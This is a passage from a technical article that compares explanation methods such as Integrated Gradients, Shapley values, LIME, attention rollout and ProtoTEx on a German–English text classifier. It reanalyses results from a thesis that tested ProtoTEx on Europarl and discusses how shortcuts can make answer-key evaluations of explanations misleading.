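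The baseline is a harder problem. The recommended baseline has a near-zero score, but a trained classifier may not be neutral when it receives zero vectors. Suppose the toy model added a constant 2 to the log-odds of German. It would then give an empty text a 0.881 probability of being German, and each token of the German sentence would get only 0.012 of the probability instead of 0.05. In log-odds, each token would still get 1. The points along the path are odd too, because BERT has never read a word whose vector is halfway between zero and the vector for *Bericht*.

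Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a bad method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input. They argued that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Because axioms describe the formula, a task with a known answer can still reveal a poor baseline, too few integration steps or a bug in the code.

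### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the problem of sharing out a joint gain among the players in a game. Start with an empty text, add the tokens in some order, and record how much each one changes the output when it enters. A token's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders, or equivalently

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

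where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present.

In the German sentence, the first token to enter raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, the second raises it to 0.881, and the tenth adds 0.00008. Each token enters at each position in a tenth of the orders, so its average contribution is 0.05, the same as for Integrated Gradients. Removing one token from the full sentence measures only what it adds when it enters last, which is 0.00008.

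The two methods differ slightly on the mixed text, though neither result is wrong. A German token has a Shapley value of 0.168 and an English token −0.156. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a larger difference, using the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and the inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the value that limits the output, while the Shapley method splits it equally. They consider preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

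The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets and a hundred have about $10^{30}$, so software such as SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that SHAP took 11.6 seconds per text with 5,000 samples, while Integrated Gradients took 0.02 seconds.

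Removal scores and Shapley values also require a definition of an "absent" token. Sarpong and Commey set out three options: fill the gap with a fixed reference, with a random draw from a set of references, or with a draw that fits the features still present. Under the last option, the word that fills a gap in a German sentence would nearly always be German. Replacing any single word would then leave even the log-odds unchanged, and removal scores would all be close to zero. Shapley values would not, because each token still gets credit for the orders in which it comes first and reveals the language.

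### LIME

LIME also deletes tokens in many combinations, but it fits a linear model to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME looks for the numbers $b$ and $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(z) - b - \sum_i \phi_i z_i \Big)^2,$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ sets how much a given shortened text counts. Texts closer to the original usually count for more.

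The toy's log-odds are linear, so LIME recovers 1 and −1 whatever the sample weights. The probability is not linear, so its LIME scores depend heavily on the weights. If LIME drops each token with probability one half and weights all samples equally, every token in the German sentence gets 0.017. The typical sample keeps about five German tokens, which is enough to saturate the classifier. If almost all the weight goes to texts with at most one token missing, the score shrinks to the removal score of 0.00008. Readers cannot interpret the size of LIME scores unless the paper also reports its sampling and weighting.

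LIME is slow as well. According to *AtMan* (2023), LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs of the model and are impractical for large language models. On smaller classifiers, Leemann and colleagues found that LIME took about 4 seconds per text with 5,000 samples.

### Log-odds or probability?

The table gives each method's scores for the toy classifier's probability of German. LIME drops each token with probability one half and weights all samples equally.

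| Method | German sentence, any token | Mixed text, German token | Mixed text, English token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | 0.00008 | 0.150 | −0.072 |
| Gradient times input | 0.00005 | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.050 | 0.190 | −0.190 |
| Shapley values | 0.050 | 0.168 | −0.156 |
| LIME | 0.017 | 0.158 | −0.158 |

All five methods rank every German token above every English one, so all five would get a hit in the pointing game. They differ in the size of their scores. An evaluator who sets a fixed threshold, or who averages raw scores over many texts, would wrongly conclude that removal and gradients fail on pure German sentences.

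Published definitions differ on which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for an output between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey use the score before softmax. For the same German sentence, Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.05 with the first output and 1 with the second.

It seems better to score the German–English check on log-odds and keep the probability for the separate question of whether the model's answer would change. The check is meant to find out which tokens count as evidence for German, and log-odds show this without tiny numbers and rounding errors. The probability is still worth reporting for that second question, since it is what the user sees, and in a sentence with ten German words no single word matters much to the answer.

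### Scores from attention

Attention-based methods use attention weights, which the toy classifier doesn't have, so this example uses a small two-layer Transformer instead. In it, every token, including the extra one at the front, attends equally to the ten words of a text.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, assumes that information from different tokens mixes in proportion to the attention weights. Each layer also adds a token's old vector to its new one, so the method averages the layer's attention matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$ and then multiplies the layers together:

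$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}.$$

The row of $R$ for the front token holds the scores. After one layer, the front token's own score is 0.5 and each word's score is 0.05. After two layers, the front token's score is 0.25 and each word's is 0.075. With six German and four English words, the German words receive 60 per cent of the words' total score, which is the chance level.

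More layers would not help, because the formula does not depend on the class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates each token's contribution regardless of which class scores highest. Rollout therefore gives the same explanation for "German" as for "English". A real classifier might attend strongly to *the* because it counts against German, and rollout would then highlight *the* in a text classified as German.

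Rollout can still find the tokens that matter in either direction. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with blank-out scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, however, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 over 100 texts. Gradients can also be wrong, so the low correlation doesn't show which method was inaccurate. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of what happens to the token vectors.

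*GlobEnc* (2022) replaces the attention weights with a measure of how much each token contributes. A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its vector is short. GlobEnc splits token $i$'s new vector into the parts that came from each token $j$, accounting for the addition of the old vector and for layer normalisation, which rescales vectors. It takes the length of each part, $\lVert x_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$, and combines these lengths across layers by rollout.

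But a length has no sign, so if German words push the front token's vector by +0.1 and English words push it by −0.1, both get a score of 0.1. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, point out that GlobEnc also skips the feed-forward network in each layer and loses information by reducing vectors to single numbers before combining the layers.

Modarressi and colleagues' own method, DecompX, carries the separate vectors through all the layers and the final classifier. It replaces each curved function in the network with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output for the input at hand. This produces a signed score for each token and class, so English words in a German text keep their negative scores. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently beats gradient-based methods and earlier methods of its own kind on standard faithfulness tests.

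### Transformers average instead of adding

Every calculation for the toy classifier relied on evidence being additive. Leemann and colleagues prove that a simplified Transformer cannot add evidence in this way, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

Their proof uses a text that repeats one token $k$ times. The attention weights must sum to 1, and identical tokens get identical weights, so each weight is $1/k$. Since the tokens also share the same value vector $v$, the attention output is

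$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v,$$

whatever $k$ is. The same argument carries through every further layer. In the toy, *der* has log-odds of 1 and *der der* has 2, but for this Transformer the two texts are the same.

The proof simplifies BERT in two ways. First, it leaves out the position information in each token's vector. Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of realistic size could use that information to undo the averaging for every possible text, but this argument about capacity doesn't rule out a good approximation on ordinary texts. Second, the proof leaves out the extra token that BERT puts at the front. With that token, a repeated word never fills the whole text, and the share of attention left for the front token could reveal how many words there are.

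The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. The researchers generated texts from ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5 and drew each text's label from the sum of its words' weights. A plain network without attention learned to add the weights, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often *perfect* appeared. A four-layer BERT gave log-odds of 2.5 for both *perfect* and *perfect perfect*, −2.6 for *worst*, and 0.0 for *worst perfect*. Texts that only repeat one word are a harsh test because they are unlike the training data, but linear models also fitted the Transformers' outputs poorly on new texts that resembled the training data.

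As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the log-odds the classifier would produce for that token alone, and its importance sets its weight when other tokens are present. In principle, running the classifier on single tokens gives the values, and running it on pairs gives the importances. For example, *worst* has a value of −2.6 and *perfect* has a value of 2.5. The output for the pair *worst perfect* is 0.0, about halfway between them, so the two words are about equally important. In practice, the software fits both numbers to several thousand short or shortened texts.

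A SLALOM model can match the toy's log-odds and still get different explanations from some methods. One such model gives every German token a value of 10, every English token a value of −10, and all tokens the same importance. It averages these values, so its log-odds equal the toy's on every text of ten tokens. But removing a token from a German sentence doesn't change the log-odds, because the average of nine tens is still ten. LIME with half the tokens dropped returns 0.02 instead of 1 if an empty text counts as 0. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients still return 1 if the attention weights stay fixed, and Shapley values are also still 1. Explaining the log-odds therefore doesn't always solve the problem of redundant tokens.

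Removal gives neutral tokens even odder scores. Adding one number with a value of 0 and the same importance to the ten German words lowers the log-odds to 9.09. Removing the number brings them back to 10, while removing a German word brings them to 9, so the number gets a removal score of −0.91 and each German word gets 0.09. Both scores correctly describe the classifier, but anyone who ignored the signs would think the method had picked the number as the main evidence. The effect would be smaller if numbers had low importance.

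When fitted to Transformers trained on the ten-word texts, SLALOM had an average squared error of 0.10 for a two-layer BERT, compared with 0.28 for a linear model. The gain was small for a one-layer GPT-2, at 0.17 compared with 0.20. When the researchers deleted up to ten tokens from real texts, a version of SLALOM fitted to predict the resulting change in output had up to 70 per cent less error than the next best method.

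The pointing game, however, depends only on which tokens rank highest, not on how well the scores predict the size of a change. One test on film reviews adds the highest-scored tokens to a text first, and lower results are better. For BERT, LIME scored 0.024, SHAP 0.026, SLALOM between 0.023 and 0.031, and Integrated Gradients 0.557. The averaging argument doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients did so much worse, because it gives sensible scores in both the adding and the averaging classifier. The cause is probably something both classifiers leave out, such as the choice of baseline or the way a real network's attention shifts along the path from baseline to input.

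## What happened when the check was tried on BERT?

The only known trial of a German–English check on BERT is part of Böck's 2023 thesis at the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria. BERT learned to separate the languages almost perfectly. The trial tested one explanation method, ProtoTEx. Even when its answers were nearly always right, about half of the training sentences it gave as explanations were in the wrong language. Böck dropped the method, but it is not clear that ProtoTEx itself was at fault.

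### An almost perfect classifier

Europarl is a parallel corpus, so each line of the English file translates the same line of the German one. Böck took the first 15,000 lines in German and the next 15,000 in English so that no sentence appeared in both languages, but the two halves therefore come from different debates. Of the 30,000 sentences, 21,600 were used for training and 5,400 for validation, which determines when training stops. The remaining 3,000 formed the test set (1,524 German and 1,476 English).

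The model was bert-base-uncased, a version of BERT that was pre-trained on English and ignores capital letters and accents. After six passes through the training data, it labelled 2,990 of the 3,000 test sentences correctly (99.67 per cent).

Böck tried LIME, Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc only on counter speech, so the language trial provides no evidence about methods that score words. These three explain an existing model, and Böck could have run them on this classifier too. ProtoTEx is itself a classifier and learns its prototypes during training, so Böck first used the easy language task to check whether those prototypes made sense.

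### How ProtoTEx works

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoTEx*, developed the method to detect propaganda in news sentences. An encoder such as BERT turns a sentence into a vector $x$. The next layer holds $m$ prototypes, which are vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$ in the same space, and computes the squared distance from the sentence to each of them:

$$d_j = \lVert x - p_j \rVert^2.$$

A final linear layer multiplies these distances by learned weights to get a score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two prototypes, and a sentence has a squared distance of 1 to the German one and 9 to the English one. With weights of −0.5 and 0.5, the score for German is −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4. With the opposite weights, the score for English is −4. The probability of German is then 0.9997.

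To explain an answer, ProtoTEx finds the five prototypes closest to the new sentence and shows the user the training sentence nearest to each.

During training, the model minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j} \min_i \lVert p_j - x_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \min_j \lVert p_j - x_i \rVert^2.$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ penalises wrong classifications. The middle term pulls every prototype towards at least one of the $n$ training sentences, so that there is a suitable sentence to show for it. The last term pulls every training sentence towards at least one prototype, which makes the sentences form clusters. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly these two terms affect the loss.

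Das and colleagues call the explanations faithful by design because the final layer receives only the distances to the prototypes. This is a good argument for trusting the distances, but it doesn't cover the training sentences shown to represent the prototypes. If the training sentence nearest to a prototype is still far from it, that sentence represents the prototype poorly.

Das and colleagues also adapted their method to propaganda, using 19 prototypes for propaganda, the positive class, and one for all other sentences, the negative class. They did this because a sentence counts as propaganda based on something it contains, such as a loaded phrase, whereas the other sentences share only the lack of such phrases. In training, they kept the classes apart by setting the distance between a sentence and any prototype of the other class to infinity.

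The method worked on a dataset of 21,230 sentences. Its F1 score, which combines how many propaganda sentences a model finds with how many of the sentences it flags are propaganda, averaged 0.75 over the two classes. BART, the Transformer used as the method's encoder, also scored 0.75 without prototypes, and the larger version of BERT scored 0.73.

German and English don't have this asymmetry, because an English sentence has words of its own and doesn't merely lack German ones. There is no obvious reason to give one language far more prototypes than the other, but Böck followed the published recommendations of 19 and 1 or 49 and 1.

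### The results

Böck trained three ProtoTEx models on the Europarl sentences, using bert-base-uncased as the encoder, and sometimes changed the number of prototypes between training and testing. The table gives the results in per cent. "Match" is the share of training sentences offered as explanations that had the right class. Böck calculated it only for some settings.

| Prototypes in training | Prototypes in testing | Accuracy, first run | Accuracy, second run | Match |
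|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (longer training) | 20 | 98.03 | 98.03 | 51.85 |
| 20 | 20 | 87.07 | 87.07 | 37.58 |
| 20 | 50 | 50.8 | 49.2 | not given |
| 50 | 20 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 60.87 |
| 50 | 50 | 37.7 | 37.7 | not given |

The best model trained for 169 epochs, until its results on the validation sentences stopped improving, and made 59 mistakes in 3,000, compared with BERT's 10. The model with 87.07 per cent had the same settings but trained for only 50 epochs. The model with 50 prototypes also trained for only 50, so some of the poor results may come from stopping too early.

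A match of 51.85 per cent is hard to defend for a tool meant to help people. A user might see a German sentence correctly classified as German, with several English sentences given as the reason. Böck concluded that the examples were unreliable and excluded ProtoTEx from the rest of the study.

In the paper that followed, Böck and colleagues report only that ProtoTEx failed on counter speech, where its accuracy was about 52 per cent, close to guessing, and it gave examples from the wrong class. They leave out the language test, which was more informative because the examples were still wrong even though the classifier was right 98 per cent of the time. On counter speech, the classifier had learned almost nothing that could be explained, so its odd examples are no surprise.

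### What the failed models were answering

An accuracy of 50.8 per cent is close to chance, and it is also exactly the share of German sentences in the test set (1,524 out of 3,000). A model that always answered "German" would get this score. Its average recall would be 0.5, because it would find all of the German sentences and none of the English ones, and its average precision would be 0.254. Böck reports these same values. The 49.2 per cent in the other run likewise fits a model that always answered "English".

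The 37.7 per cent accuracy is stranger, because guessing would do better. The thesis doesn't print the individual counts, but only one set of counts fits its reported accuracy, precision and recall. The model labelled 34 of the 1,524 German sentences as German and 1,097 of the 1,476 English sentences as English. It rarely labelled a sentence as German, and when it did, the sentence was English 92 per cent of the time. Swapping all of its labels would raise the accuracy to 62.3 per cent.

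This model had learned something about the languages but applied it in reverse. Mixed-up labels, a sign error, or training that stopped at a bad moment could cause this. A change in the number of prototypes between training and testing could not be the cause, because this model had 50 in both.

The same calculation shows that the 87.07 per cent model got every English sentence right and labelled 388 German ones as English. Since all its errors went in one direction, its main problem may have been a poorly placed boundary between the languages. Too little training could also explain the errors, since the longer run with the same settings removed most of them.

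### Prototypes without training

Changing the number of prototypes after training is risky because the final layer has learned weights for each prototype. If 20 prototypes become 50, the program needs 30 new vectors and 30 new sets of weights.

Testing a trained model twice on the same sentences should give the same accuracy both times. On Europarl it did, except when the model was trained with 20 prototypes and tested with 50, where the answers flipped from all German to all English. On counter speech, the accuracy changed between runs only when Böck trained with 20 prototypes and tested with 30. The results were unstable only when the test used more prototypes than the training, which suggests that the program filled the gaps with new random numbers each time.

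The new prototypes could also affect the old ones, because Das and colleagues rescale each sentence's distances to the prototypes relative to one another before the final layer uses them. Rescaling is meant to make the prototypes more varied, and it raised the number of different sentences among the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes from 17 to 88, out of a possible 100. But it also means that adding 30 random prototypes changes the values for the 20 trained ones. Removing 30 prototypes from a model trained with 50 changes the values for the remaining 20 too, which may be why that model gave the same answer to every sentence.

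Böck considered it a weakness of ProtoTEx that its performance depended so heavily on the number of prototypes. This criticism is fair when models are trained with different numbers of prototypes, but not when the number is changed after training, because that removes or adds parts of a finished network. An ordinary BERT classifier would probably also fail if someone replaced some of its weights with random ones.

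### The highest possible match

The two models with 20 prototypes in both training and testing don't have this problem, but their match scores were only 51.85 and 37.58 per cent. A score of 100 per cent was impossible, however, with 19 prototypes for one language and one for the other.

Suppose German is the negative class and ProtoTEx works perfectly. For a German sentence, the nearest prototype is the German one, and the training sentence that represents it is German. But ProtoTEx shows five different prototypes, and the other four can only be English. The match for this sentence is therefore one in five. An English sentence can get five English examples, a match of five in five. Averaged over the test set, the highest possible match is

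$$\frac{1{,}524 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 1{,}476 \times 1}{3{,}000} = 0.594.$$

If English is the negative class, the limit is 60.6 per cent. Neither the thesis nor Das and colleagues make this calculation, which assumes that the sentence nearest to each prototype belongs to the prototype's own class. This is reasonable because training pulls prototypes only towards sentences of their own class. Das and colleagues also found that the closest prototype to a negative sentence was always the negative one.

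Even a useless explanation would score about 50 per cent. If ProtoTEx showed the same five sentences for every input, the match would be between 49.2 and 50.8 per cent, because German examples match the German half of the test set and English examples match the other half. A perfect explanation would score about 60 per cent. The best model's 51.85 per cent is still close to useless, but it is 8 or 9 points below the achievable maximum rather than 48 points below 100.

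The original propaganda detector would look even worse by this measure. Only 35.2 per cent of its sentences contained propaganda, so its highest possible match was about 48 per cent. Das and colleagues showed people the five examples and asked them to predict the model's answer. The participants were right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent when the examples were random. The gain may have been small partly because at least four of the five examples for every negative sentence came from propaganda prototypes.

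The limit does not explain two of the scores. The 37.58 per cent is well below even the score for showing everyone the same sentences, so that model's examples must have tended to be in the opposite language. The 60.87 per cent is slightly above both limits, so at least one assumption behind the calculation was probably wrong for that model, which had lost 30 of its prototypes.

### Which class, and how many examples?

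In the text, Böck describes the match as a comparison between the examples and the class the model predicted, but the heading of the results table refers to the true class. For the best model, this difference could change the match by at most two percentage points, because the predicted and true classes differed for only 59 sentences.

Whether the comparison was with the predicted class or the true class matters much more for the model that always answered "German", which had the highest match. If it was with the predicted class, 60.87 per cent only means that about 61 per cent of the examples were German. A model that always answered "German" and always showed German examples would score 100 per cent. If it was with the true class, the result is more interesting, because the examples must have varied with the language of the sentence even though the answer never did.

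The thesis also doesn't give the number of examples behind these percentages. However, 14 out of 27 is 51.85 per cent, and 14 out of 23 is 60.87 per cent. This may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if Böck had counted a few dozen examples instead of thousands. With 27 examples, the true match could easily be anywhere between 33 and 71 per cent, so the result would not distinguish a useless explanation from the best one possible. A small sample could also explain why 60.87 per cent is slightly too high.

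### The identical class test

A better-defined measure was available. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, propose the identical class test for methods that explain an answer with a training example. If $R$ measures how relevant a training example is to the sentence, the method takes the most relevant one and passes if its label $\bar{y}$ equals the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

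$$(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \underset{z \in D}{\arg\max}\; R(z_{\text{test}}, z), \qquad \bar{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $D$ is the training data. The score is the share of test sentences that pass. As *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes, a method that picks examples at random has an expected score of $1/C$ when there are $C$ equally common classes, so its expected score on two languages is 50 per cent.

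This test suits ProtoTEx better than averaging over five examples does, because it counts only the top example. One German prototype is enough to give every German sentence a German example, so a perfect model with one German prototype and 19 English ones would still score 100 per cent. The score also uses the predicted class, which removes the ambiguity in Böck's measure.

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 ways of finding relevant examples for ordinary classifiers, using two datasets each of images, text and tables. They excluded models like ProtoTEx, which are designed to provide explanations with their predictions. Looking up the nearest training example in the network's last hidden layer passed 88.0 per cent of the time on average. Influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a test example would grow if a given training example were missing, passed only 37.2 per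 cent of the time. They kept returning the same few training examples, whatever the class, because those examples had unusually large gradients.

The best method, at 99.6 per cent, compares the direction of two gradients of the loss and ignores their length. But this method has an advantage that matters a great deal for two languages. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure is

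$$R(z, z') = \cos(r, r') \cos(x, x'),$$

where $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, which is written as 1 for the given class and 0 for the other. Take a sentence labelled German to which the classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of German. Its $r$ is (0.9 − 1, 0.1 − 0), or (−0.1, 0.1). For an English sentence with a 0.2 probability of German, $r$ is (0.2, −0.2), which points in exactly the opposite direction. With two classes, $\cos(r, r')$ is always 1 for equal labels and −1 for different ones.

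If the inputs are word counts, $\cos(x, x')$ is never negative, so the most relevant example will have the predicted label as long as a sentence with that label shares a word with the test sentence. This is true even if the classifier's weights are random. On a German–English task, this method would pass almost automatically, and passing would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

A method that ignored the model and chose the training sentence that shares the most words with the test sentence would also do well, since the two will nearly always be in the same language. Hanawa and colleagues therefore treat the identical class test as a minimum requirement for plausibility, not faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they apply Adebayo and colleagues' parameter-randomisation test to the ranking of the training examples, which should change when the model's weights are randomised. Ranking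 by shared words would fail this test because the ranking would stay the same.

An explanation can fail the identical class test and still be faithful. ProtoTEx may recognise German partly by a text's large distance from the English prototypes. If so, leaving out the English examples would hide part of the calculation. Böck suggests that future work should take prototypes only from the target class. This would make the explanations look sensible and match the predicted class more often, but it could do so by removing evidence the model used.

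Hanawa and colleagues also offer a harder version, the identical subclass test. To apply it to languages, one could train a classifier to separate German and Spanish from English and French, and require a German example for every German sentence. A Spanish example would count as a failure even though it has the right label. If the four languages were equally common, random choice would be right a quarter of the time.

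### Similar trouble with logical fallacies

Other researchers had found ProtoTEx's examples confusing before Böck did. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) includes prototypes among several methods for recognising types of bad argument. According to Böck and colleagues, that study extended ProtoTEx from two classes to many, replaced the encoder with Electra, another Transformer, and got inconsistent prototypes. Böck reports that its researchers blamed this on the similarity between classes of fallacy.

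The language test is useful here because German and English are too different for similarity between the classes to explain the problem. But the two studies are not fully independent, since Böck adapted code from the fallacy project as well as the original ProtoTEx code. A mistake in the shared code could cause the same problem in both.

Böck and colleagues also cite the original ProtoTEx paper, by Das and colleagues, as a case of examples from the wrong class. The main problem Das and colleagues describe, however, is that many prototypes share the same few training sentences. They found that negative sentences were always closest to the negative prototype, which suggests that their model would have passed the identical class test on those sentences.

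### Finding the cause

The best model's final layer received only the distances to 20 prototypes, yet it labelled 98.03 per cent of the sentences correctly. The encoder and the distances therefore did separate German from English, so something must have gone wrong between the distances and the sentences that the user saw.

The simplest possibility is that the main fault was choosing 19 prototypes for one language and one for the other. An evaluator could check this by calculating the match rate separately for each language. A working model with too few German prototypes would match about 20 per cent of the time on German sentences and nearly always on English ones. If both rates were near 50 per cent, the examples would be unrelated to the sentence's language, and the uneven split of prototypes could not explain the result.

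The lookup may also be faulty. The program has to match each vector to its training sentence, and it will show the wrong sentences if their order changes between the two steps. With only 20 prototypes, such a mistake could push the match well above or below 50 per cent by chance, which might explain the 37.58 per cent. Checking this would take a few minutes and only requires printing the sentences nearest to each prototype, since those nearest to an English prototype should all be English.

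The prototypes might also lie far from all the training sentences. The final layer can still use distances to such prototypes, but the nearest sentence is then a poor guide to what they represent. The middle part of the loss should prevent this if $\lambda_1$ is large enough. One could check whether it did by comparing each prototype's distance to its nearest sentence with the usual distance between sentences.

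The adapted code needs to be checked on the original propaganda data with the original encoder, where it should give an average F1 score close to 0.75. A much lower score would point to a mistake in the adaptation. The written description has at least one error. Böck calls one of the distances in the loss a Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences), but Das and colleagues use squared Euclidean distances throughout. Since Böck started from published code, the error probably did not affect the experiment.

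It would also help to compare ProtoTEx with a simpler method. The ordinary BERT classifier, which is 99.67 per cent accurate, already produces a vector for every training sentence, so an evaluator could find the nearest one for each test sentence. If this method passed the identical class test almost every time and ProtoTEx did not, the prototypes would be causing the failures, not the encoder or the data.

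A fair test of ProtoTEx would give each language ten prototypes, keep the same 20 for testing, and train until the validation results stopped improving. All five examples could then be in the right language for every sentence. If the match still stayed near 50 per cent over several training runs, with code that reproduced the propaganda results, it would be reasonable to blame ProtoTEx. The trial doesn't show that prototypes are a bad way to explain a Transformer, but Böck was choosing methods to show to users, and dropping ProtoTEx was sensible because the examples were no help to them, whatever the cause.

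## Can a model tell the languages apart for the wrong reasons?

A classifier can separate German sentences from English ones almost perfectly without relying on the words of either language, if the two sets of sentences also differ in some other way. Researchers call such a difference a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the data but isn't what the designer meant the task to test. Böck's BERT model labelled 99.67 per cent of its test sentences correctly, but its data contained several possible shortcuts, and no published test shows whether the model used any of them.

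### Different debates

Böck's German and English sentences come from different parts of Europarl, so they differ in speakers, countries and subjects as well as in language. One German sentence printed in the thesis is *Unsere Vorschläge betreffen vor allem das Alter der Öltanker* ("Our proposals mainly concern the age of oil tankers"). If the whole debate on tankers is in the German half, then in sentences that contain a ship's name, the name would predict "German" as reliably as *der* does.

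High test accuracy doesn't show that a model tells the languages apart for the right reasons. Böck shuffled the sentences, so one sentence from a speech can be in the training data and another in the test data. A name that predicts the label in training then also predicts it in the test.

Still, topics and names are much weaker cues than common words like *der* and *the*. Very few sentences mention a ship, so relying on ships would do little to improve the model's accuracy in training. Punctuation is a more likely problem because nearly every sentence has some. When two cues are each sufficient, a model may rely on either one. Zhang and colleagues' image network, for example, used only the objects at the edge.

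### What BERT receives

One of the printed English sentences contains *Parliament' s*, with a space after the apostrophe. BERT cannot use this apparent formatting quirk to identify the English file, because its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, discards spaces and makes every punctuation mark a separate token. *Parliament's* and *Parliament' s* both become *parliament*, an apostrophe and *s*. A model such as GPT-2, whose tokens record spaces, could use the extra space as a clue.

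The apostrophe and the single *s* do reach BERT, and they are far more common in English than in German. Whether they count as a shortcut is debatable, since the possessive is part of English grammar.

Uncased models like Böck's remove capitals and accents, a step described in Apache OpenNLP's software manual *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*. *Öltanker* becomes *oltanker*, *für* ("for") becomes *fur*, and *Alter* ("age") becomes identical to the English verb *alter*. Capitals and umlauts would be good evidence of German, but Böck's model never receives them. To find out which words are unambiguous, an evaluator should therefore compare the stripped spellings.

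The letter ß survives because Unicode doesn't treat it as an accented *s*. It appears in another printed sentence, *Ich bin dankbar dafür, daß die Kommission ein Aktionsprogramm angenommen hat* ("I am grateful that the Commission has adopted an action programme"). A spelling reform has since changed *daß* to *dass*. A classifier that relied on *daß* would be using real evidence of German, but newer texts would lack it.

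A classifier could also learn that text with many word fragments is German, since the model's English vocabulary breaks up many German words. *WordPiece tokenization*, a tutorial, describes how BERT's tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with the rest. With the tutorial's tiny vocabulary, *bugs* becomes *b*, *u* and *gs*.

A classifier might label text as German only because it isn't English. An evaluator could test this with sentences in French, Polish and Finnish. If the classifier labelled nearly all of them German with high confidence, it could probably produce that label without any German words in the input.

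### Four cases

The classifier may rely on German words or on a shortcut, such as a type of quotation mark, and the explanation may highlight either one. The designer's answer key contains only German words.

| | Explanation highlights German words | Explanation highlights the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses German words | Faithful, counts as a hit | Unfaithful, counts as a miss |
| Model uses the shortcut | Unfaithful, counts as a hit | Faithful, counts as a miss |

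When the model uses the shortcut, the key rewards the unfaithful explanation and penalises the faithful one. Let $q$ be the share of sentences where the model uses the shortcut, and let $a$ be the probability that a method highlights what the model used. If the method otherwise highlights the wrong kind of evidence, its expected score is

$$(1-q)a + q(1-a) = q + a(1-2q).$$

If the model never uses the shortcut, the score correctly equals $a$. If the model uses the shortcut in 30 per cent of sentences, a method that is right about the model 90 per cent of the time scores only 66 per cent. A program that highlights German words from a dictionary scores 100 per cent, although it is right about the model only 70 per cent of the time. When $q$ is above one half, more faithful methods get lower scores.

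Changing the answer key doesn't solve the problem. The origin rule, which labels every token by the sentence it came from, would count the quotation mark as German. A faithful method would then score a hit for highlighting it, but the designer might never notice that the model had used a shortcut. Shortcuts based on topic words are even harder to catch. *Öltanker* ("oil tanker") is German under any rule, so a hit on it doesn't show whether the model responded to the language or to the subject.

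A method could also highlight the whole sentence, which would include whatever the model used. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, points out that the full input is technically a faithful explanation, so the size of an explanation matters too.

### When the answer key is wrong

Graph neural networks process points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. To test explanations of these networks, researchers often plant a pattern of links in a graph, label the graph by that pattern and expect the explanation to identify it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) criticise this kind of test in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

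*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes one objection about a network's default answer. Suppose pattern A marks one class and pattern B the other. The network can learn to detect only B and output "A" whenever B is missing. No explanation method can then find pattern A in the network's computation, because the network doesn't use it.

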